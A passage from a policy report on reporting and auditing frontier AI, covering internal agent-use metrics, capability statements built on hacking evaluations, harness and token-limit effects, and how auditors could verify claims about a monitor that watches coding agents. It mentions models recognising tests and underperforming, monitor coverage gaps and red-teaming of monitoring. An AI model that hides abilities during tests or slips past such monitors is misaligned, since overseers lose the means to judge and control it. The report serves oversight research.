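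The median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over the same months, agents' running time rose from 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work to 5.7 per researcher. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the second figure. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

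A government could learn from this that internal use was growing fast enough to justify frequent reports. It could also learn where agents were still unreliable. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The September report also describes how OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. (Those figures imply that Astra-class work had been using roughly a quarter of the total.) A government that restricted one model without asking about the rest might therefore slow a company's research much less than it expected.

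But the figures leave out basic facts. They give percentages of computing power without a total. OpenAI's chart of spending per researcher climbs steeply from late July, and the report does not explain why. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could only guess that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A notice of wider internal use would have given the date.

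The success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so a 46% rate does not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. If researchers got better at picking suitable tasks, the rate would rise even with the same model. OpenAI gives this warning itself, and it changed its method for the November comparison. In September, an AI classifier had judged whether each task succeeded, and the published rates left out uncertain cases. If most of those were failures, the true rate was lower. Switching to a more expensive model would likewise raise the spending figures even if nobody did more work.

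The best evidence on whether AI is building its successor comes from interviews. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI staff were asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator would want to know what those insights were and who checked them, but the report would have to be confidential because the information would also be useful to competitors.

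Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude provided some of the ratings. Readers can't compare this share of work with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

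Even imperfect internal figures help outsiders check what they have been told. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. One benchmark-based estimate was 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Part of the gap is to be expected, because the comparison mixes tidy tests with messy office work. But a government that planned only from benchmarks would not know the gap existed.

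OpenAI has given no date for another update and could stop publishing if the numbers became embarrassing. The company says that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

### What other companies disclose

Two academic indices cover more of the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. The drop is partly due to new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not prove that each company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happened after release.

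For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in 45 fields of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They found no published results of internal safety testing for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside safety testing for 23.

Both indices describe practice before SB 53 took effect, which makes them a useful baseline for judging the law. They measure whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true, so a company could score 95 with false answers. The transparency index also rewards publication, so a confidential report to a government would not raise a company's score, however useful it was.

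### Cost, and categories that go out of date

Reports take up the time of engineers and lawyers, and a small company has fewer of both. When SB 53 was still a bill, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, responded to this concern in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, saying that the bill covered only a few well-resourced companies and would write into law promises those companies had already made. That is a good answer for frontier developers, but it doesn't apply to the wholesaler, which would need the automatic updates and short forms described earlier.

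The measurements themselves can be cheap. An average TasteVal attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 in model and computing charges. Six attempts at each of the eight problems would cost about $13,500, less than the median OpenAI researcher's agents use in six days. Staff time, legal review and redaction would probably add much more than the cost of the test itself. But a company that already counts its agents' running hours could report the number with little extra work.

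Kierans and colleagues also argue that good documentation saves money, because it helps a careful company defend itself in court and get insurance. They rely on research into nuclear operators, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough governance records could reduce liability. This may be too optimistic for AI, since a record showing that a company knew about a danger can also help the people suing it. Whoever designs the reporting forms can learn more from their account of Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where operators followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. A steward could similarly file every notice on time and put nothing important in it.

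Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. A reporting rule would cost less for a company that already collects the data than for its competitors, so this support does not show what the rule would cost them.

Another worry is that the law will lock in today's categories. "Training run" may become a poor unit if models learn continuously, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more capable models as developers get better results from the same hardware. *Trust but Verify* describes the resulting dilemma for legislators, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence for later laws.

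California also requires its Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and developments relevant to the law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A legislative analysis of the bill described this as guidance on redefining the law's scope as the technology changes. The department can only advise, so an outdated definition stays in force until legislators vote to change it. Revision would be quicker if the statute set the duty to report and let the agency amend the list of events after public comment.

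Frequent amendments would also cause problems, because nobody can follow a trend if the definition changes every year. OpenAI's change of method in November shows how soon a measure can change. When an agency replaces a measure, it should make stewards report both the old and the new one for at least two quarters, so that officials can tell whether the AI has changed or only the way it is measured.

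## Reporting what the AI can do

A notice of further training lets an official know that a developer has changed a model, but not what the model can now do. The steward also has to report the AI's abilities, including ones it has never used. If an AI purchasing agent could break into a bank's computers but has only bought cardboard boxes, its logs won't show that ability, so somebody has to test for it.

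For most agents, the developer should run the test. The wholesaler from the earlier examples cannot test whether its purchasing agent could hack a supplier, and if every customer of the same model ran the test, they would repeat one another's work. The developer could file one statement in the register for each model version. The wholesaler would then add its own changes, such as the software and tools it built around the model.

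### What a capability statement contains

A developer could write in the risk summaries it sends to California that its model "showed no dangerous hacking ability" without saying what tests it had run. A usable statement needs eight items. The sample here fills them in for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a test on a simulated company network that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. The running times come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the dates come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

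| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Taking over a company network without human help |
| Threshold that matters | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
| Test | Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in |
| Tools and effort allowed | A computer with standard hacking tools; no internet access; cyber safeguards off; the median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) |
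| Attempts and successes | 12 attempts, 12 successes |
| Uncertainty | True success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence; a set-up error made the task easier than intended |
| Who ran it | AISI, a government body |
| Version tested | A pre-release version, from 10 to 13 November 2026 |

A score is meaningful in relation to the threshold, the level at which the developer has promised to act. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evidence by threshold, with separate tests for each level of biological, cyber and self-improvement ability. But one level can cover quite different skills. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

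The Zero Energy result supports the claim about new attacks but is weaker evidence about finding flaws across many real systems. The security testing firm Irregular examined that ability more directly in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier Astra model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, but solved none in the top "Elite" tier. A steward should say which part of the definition its evidence supports.

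The form should also allow the answer "we don't know". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. If developers had to choose between yes and no, they would be tempted to choose no until the tests were finished.

The version matters because developers keep training a model under the same name. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version did so in 6 of 10. An official who saw both figures without the versions might think one was a mistake. Even with the versions, ten attempts each is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more by luck about 18% of the time. The newer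 version also solved an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had solved, which makes a real improvement more likely.

### The same model with different software

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with one harness and 70.3% with another. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both scores from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

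ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses as used with the previous model. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, even though the adapted run cost less ($19,000, compared with $26,000).

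Another company's model responds this strongly too. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on the same benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect from keeping the older GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

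A steward should report two scores, one from a standard harness and one from the best harness it can find. The standard harness stays the same from one report to the next, so a government can use its scores to compare models and follow a trend. The best harness gives a better idea of what somebody could get the model to do, but a steward has little reason to look hard for it when the ability is dangerous. Companies compete to find the harness that wins a puzzle benchmark, but they don't benefit in the same way from finding one that makes their model better at committing crimes.

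Outsiders may find a capability that the steward doesn't report. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. With a harness, which took only a little extra software, other models could do the same job. A government that had used the first ranking to decide which models to restrict would have restricted Mythos and overlooked the others. Because such software can change what a model can do, and the developer may never see it, the wholesaler has to report what it builds around a model.

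A token limit can hide an ability just as easily. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 29 times as many. Under that limit, the testers would have stopped such a run near the beginning and recorded a failure.

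### When the AI fails every time

Suppose a developer has its model try to break into a test network 20 times, and the model fails every time. These failures do not justify reporting that the model cannot break in.

If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which 20 straight failures would have a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^20 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14, so the result is still compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

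More attempts lower this ceiling slowly. After ten failures without a success, it is 26%. A developer would need 59 such failures to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 299 attempts would cost about $50,000. A frontier developer could afford that, though a university group that wanted to repeat the test probably could not.

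An agent that breaks into a network in only 1% of attempts can still be dangerous if someone can run it many times. If a thousand copies each made one attempt, about ten would succeed.

The calculation is also valid only if the attempts are independent. If a broken password tool ruined all 20, the developer has learned almost nothing about the model. The developer should confirm that the model can solve an easier task with the same set-up, and vary the instructions between attempts.

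The same arithmetic gives a lower bound for a model that always succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 attempts put the true success rate at 0.05^(1/12) or higher, which is the 78% in the sample statement. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model has the ability, and a model may still have it no matter how many attempts fail.

When results are mixed, the reported success rate can depend heavily on how the steward counts them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, or 64%, where a scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once. The firm's later report on GPT-6 Astra gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate on the same suite as 27%. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the 64%, while a company that wants to use the model to test its defences cares about the 27%. A steward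 should report both figures and the number of attempts at each scenario.

### A benchmark, a simulated attack and a trial with people

Benchmarks are the cheapest evidence to collect. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so a developer can run it on every new version and compare the results. But most benchmarks test skills separately, and an AI that has each skill may still fail to combine them. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that tested skills separately. It finished The Last Ones, a test that required it to combine such skills in a 32-step attack, only three times in ten.

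The choice of test can also change how models compare. The Decoder reports AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. They matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 separate cyber tasks, but were further behind on simulated networks. A government that saw only the first result would overestimate how close freely available models had come to the best ones.

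A simulated attack like Zero Energy comes closer to a real one. AISI built its network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include antivirus-style protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models started without login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and Zorz writes that they were given nothing else.

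GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The median cost of a run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A steward that quotes its model's best run should give the median next to it.

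The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because nobody was watching for intruders, a Windows feature that protects passwords was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have got in from outside or avoided defenders once inside. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have achieved more with a better harness, a bigger budget or a human partner.

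Researchers need a controlled trial, rather than a benchmark or a simulated network, to measure how much an AI helps a person. In such a trial, they give some people the AI, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial on laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

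Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a large effect in either direction, from about a quarter as many completions with AI to 2.6 times as many. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

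Other results suggest some benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Cell growing succeeded for 69% of people with AI and 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was slightly larger and was statistically significant.

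A company in the same position could report whichever group suited it. Hong and colleagues avoided that problem by registering their main outcome before the trial began. A steward could file its test plan with the government before running an important test, so that officials could see if the steward had dropped an unwelcome result or changed the definition of success.

The three tests would support quite different statements.

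| Evidence | What a steward could report | What the evidence does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: ARC-AGI-3 | "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one." | That the model is equally good at everyday work, or that it is dangerous |
| Simulated attack: Zero Energy | "With safeguards off, no defenders and some inside access, it took over a hardened test network in 12 of 12 runs." | That a member of the public could use it to break into a real company |
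| Controlled trial: novices in a laboratory | "Novices using mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often. The trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase." | That AI gives novices no help, or that newer models would give no more |

Trials are also slow. The participants finished in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined group with better tools might do more. Quicker tests would have to cover the time between trials, and a trial every year or two could show whether those tests still predict what people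 can do.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

When a model does badly on a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A statement about such a result should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to improve it. A score that stayed at zero after a month of work on the prompts and the harness is much more reassuring than a zero after a single afternoon of testing.

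Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a low score could reflect how a model behaves during tests rather than a lack of ability. The steward should say whether it looked for signs of this and what it found, though finding none would not rule it out.

High scores can mislead too. A model may have seen the answers during training, and a faulty set-up can make a test too easy, as the router did on Zero Energy. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding a misconfiguration. A steward's duty to correct factual errors should cover test scores. But an inspector can investigate a suspicious success by reading the log to see how the model did it. A failure is much harder to investigate, because the log cannot show what the model would have done with better instructions.

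This makes it hard to judge a claim that a model is still below a dangerous level. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

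The results in Zero Energy seem to justify that doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it finished. If the network had existed in July, a steward who recorded only successes and failures would have reported no successes, and the government would have had no warning about the next model.

Partial results might have helped. In its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, including those that failed, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An official who saw that average rise from 10 to 16 to 22 would know that full success might be close, even if no model had yet finished. So a steward should report how far its AI got in each failed attempt and at which step it stopped. Partial results are less useful when one step is far harder than the rest, since a model may be stuck there for a year and then get past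 it after a single round of training.

The steward should also say how close it thinks the AI is to the threshold. "Not crossed" could describe a model that is very weak at biology or one that missed the threshold by a single task. If Anthropic's experts expected the next version to cross the threshold, knowing that would be more useful to a government than knowing that the current version had not. Companies will hesitate to write down such forecasts, because a wrong one could embarrass them or help someone sue them. A good-faith exception like the one in the California and New York laws would work well for forecasts, provided the company keeps the evidence behind them.

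## Checking accuracy: auditors and government testers

When a steward keeps the evidence behind its reports, an outside auditor can examine it and give an opinion on whether the reports are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe in detail how this could work for frontier developers. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more audits, but the paper openly discusses what an audit can miss.

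### An audit of one sentence

Suppose a developer writes in its quarterly report on internal use, "From July to September, our monitor checked every action our coding agents took." The monitor is a separate AI model that reads what the agents do and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

The auditor first has to establish what the sentence means. "Checked" could mean that the monitor read every action within a minute, or that it stored them all and read one in ten. "Our coding agents" might leave out agents in training runs, which the company may consider experiments. The auditor therefore writes a version precise enough to be proved false, such as "From 1 July to 30 September, the monitor read every command from every coding agent that an employee started, within 24 hours." The auditor should record this wording and the planned tests before seeing any data. Otherwise the company could argue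 for a looser meaning of "checked" after seeing the results.

Next, the auditor lists the evidence that would support or contradict the claim. The agents' logs contain the commands they ran, and the monitor's records show which of those it read. The history of the monitor's settings shows when somebody switched it off. The system that issues the agents' passwords may reveal agents that the monitoring team doesn't know about. A signed statement from the head of that team is weak evidence, because the audit is supposed to test what that person believes.

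The auditor then needs access to the logs, which contain the company's source code and perhaps its customers' data, so the company will not want copies to leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use in mergers. The auditor can work on the premises or on a secured company laptop, and only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive files. The company should not be able to watch or influence the tests. If it refuses to show the settings history without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

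The simplest test is to compare the number of commands in the agents' logs with the number in the monitor's records. The logs contain 12.4 million, but the records contain only 12.15 million. The auditor traces 180,000 of the missing commands to a 31-hour outage in August. The other 70,000 came from a research team whose agents ran on machines that the monitor didn't cover.

The auditor also picks 300 of the monitor's records at random and compares them with the original commands. If all 300 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong. Finally, without warning the staff on duty, the auditor has an agent attempt 50 harmless actions that should raise an alert, such as opening a file marked off limits. The monitor flags 41 of them. The steward made no claim about detection in that sentence, but most readers would assume that a monitor that checks actions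 will notice dangerous ones.

Before signing the opinion, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company may correct factual errors, and its objections go into the record. The final opinion might read:

> The sentence is inaccurate. The monitor read 98% of the logged commands from coding agents that employees started between 1 July and 30 September. It was off for 31 hours in August and did not cover one research team. It flagged 41 of 50 test actions. We did not examine agents in training runs, and we assumed the company's logs were complete.

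The last sentence shows a government what it still doesn't know. A command that never reached the logs would be missing from both totals, and an auditor would need records from outside the company to find it. Disclosing the exclusion of training runs matters too, because readers would otherwise think the monitor covered more than it did. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), a real review with deep access, found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered.

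### What an outsider can establish

Most outside evaluators have no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice up to December 2025. They can read what the developer publishes and send requests to its public models. With that access they can't check the sentence about the monitor, or even confirm that the monitor exists, because the agents, the logs and the monitor are all inside the company.

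Outsiders are better able to check claims about a public product, though mainly to disprove them. If a developer reports that its model never writes working malware, outsiders can disprove the report by getting the model to write one working example, but even a hundred refusals would not confirm it.

An outsider also cannot see the exact conditions of the developer's tests or find out whether the developer left out bad results. The developer may have changed the filters around a model since it wrote the report, so the service now open to the public may behave differently from the one the report describes.

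### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much a reader can rely on an audit. At the higher levels, the auditor sees more, spends longer and depends less on the company's claims. The table applies the levels to the sentence about the monitor. Brundage and colleagues made the cost estimates and call them very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could say | What could still be wrong |
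|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents, written statements from the company | "The documents describe a monitor for coding agents, and we saw no glaring gap." | Staff may not do what the documents describe; the company may be hiding something |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of computing use, full safety documents, interviews with staff | "In the logs we examined, the monitor read 98% of commands." | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems; skilled fraud |
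| 3: high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system, document or employee, with continuous automated checks | "Computing records show no large group of agents outside the monitor." | Tampering with the auditor's own tools; collusion |
| 4: very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | "The monitor covered these agents, even if the company tried to deceive us." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

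The invented audit was roughly level 2, since the auditor examined the records directly but trusted the logs to be complete. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

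For a government, the most important difference is between levels 2 and 3. Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to uncover deliberate deception. A level 2 auditor would probably notice that a company had misread its own dashboard, but would probably miss a second group of agents that the company ran on separate machines and kept out of its records. So the audits that companies can buy today mostly protect the public from mistakes by honest stewards.

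The public may not realise this. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which people believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised much less. Level 1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. A government that publishes that an audit took place should therefore also publish its level.

An audit can also be right about everything it examined and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and give several examples. An auditor may examine the company's best-known product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, easy to steal. They therefore want auditors to assess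 the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Even a sound opinion goes out of date. If the developer replaced its monitor with a cheaper one in October, the opinion on July to September would still be true but would no longer help anyone judge the current risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that an opinion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. They also propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examining new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using software to watch settings that change daily.

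### Which states require an audit

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier AI developers to have an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the state's SB 315. California and New York have no comparable duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones.

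The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the work, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It must also publish a redacted version of the audit report, as the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* explains. A company with an undemanding safety framework could pass easily, because the audit tests compliance with the act, which mostly requires a developer to write a framework and follow it.

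California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that the governor signed both on 9 September 2026. Under the first, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and decide how to suspend an organisation that breaks them.

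*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) does not require anyone who develops or runs an AI system to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit. It also does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet one of the agency's standards. A designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at particular companies.

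The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must cover the scope, the results and any remedies for the faults found. It must also describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor signs the report and keeps the supporting documents for ten years.

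Those are good rules for writing an opinion, but the act gives the auditor no right to see the company's records. The report goes to the audited company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the company can withhold a report it dislikes.

Two other states have gone less far. Connecticut's pilot programme lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations and requires an evaluation of the results, according to Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, describes the programme as voluntary for AI companies. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires only a study of whether such organisations would be feasible and whether the state should license them. The study was due on 1 November 2026.

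| Law | What it creates | Who must have an audit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of compliance with the act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations that the state designates | Nobody | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of auditors | Nobody | Due by 1 January 2029 |
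| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot with up to five organisations | Nobody | Passed in 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Feasibility study | Nobody | Report due 1 November 2026 |

### California's bill for state-assigned evaluators

A new California bill would go much further than any of these laws. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). Legislators may still change the bill heavily or reject it.

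Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a California bill under which the state would assign evaluators, so a large developer could not pick a lenient one. Developers would have to assess severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly public reports on how developers divide their computing power among research, customers and reducing risk, and independent verification of the figures.

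An evaluator who works inside a company could have noticed the gap in the monitor's coverage in August, while an annual auditor might not find it until the following spring. But an evaluator who spends years in the same office may come to share the company's view of which risks matter. The state could make this less likely by moving evaluators to a different company every two years or so, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

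Congress could also block the bill. Newsweek reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced that draft when AB 1 appeared.

### Government testers

Governments also test models themselves. Britain's AISI, which ran the Zero Energy hacking test, examines some models before release. So does its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their results can contradict a developer's statement about what a model can do. If OpenAI had reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra could not take over a hardened network, AISI's results would have shown the report was false.

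Testing a model is much less useful for checking the sentence about the monitor, because that sentence describes the company's own conduct. To check it, the institutes would need logs, settings and interviews, as any auditor would. Brundage and colleagues found that a few collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access, including to internal documents and to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But as of December 2025, participation was voluntary and evaluators depended on companies' goodwill. A company that disliked an institute's findings could give it less time with the next model.

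The European Commission instead has legal powers under the AI Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

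With those powers, the Commission could ask for the monitor's records and compare the two totals itself. It is less clear whether the Commission could do this for a model that a company uses only in-house and has never put on the European market. The Commission also has to know what to ask for, and a company can answer a badly worded request truthfully without revealing much.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do most of the auditing. Public agencies struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with rapid changes in AI. Leaving audits to government would also concentrate power over AI in one institution. Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do most of the work, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Government testers would still be valuable for tests that involve secret material, such as checking whether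 a model can help design a weapon, and for repeating a sample of the private auditors' tests.

### Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. California's SB 813 also lets a verification organisation accept payment, at reasonable market rates, from the company it assesses. Both laws ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

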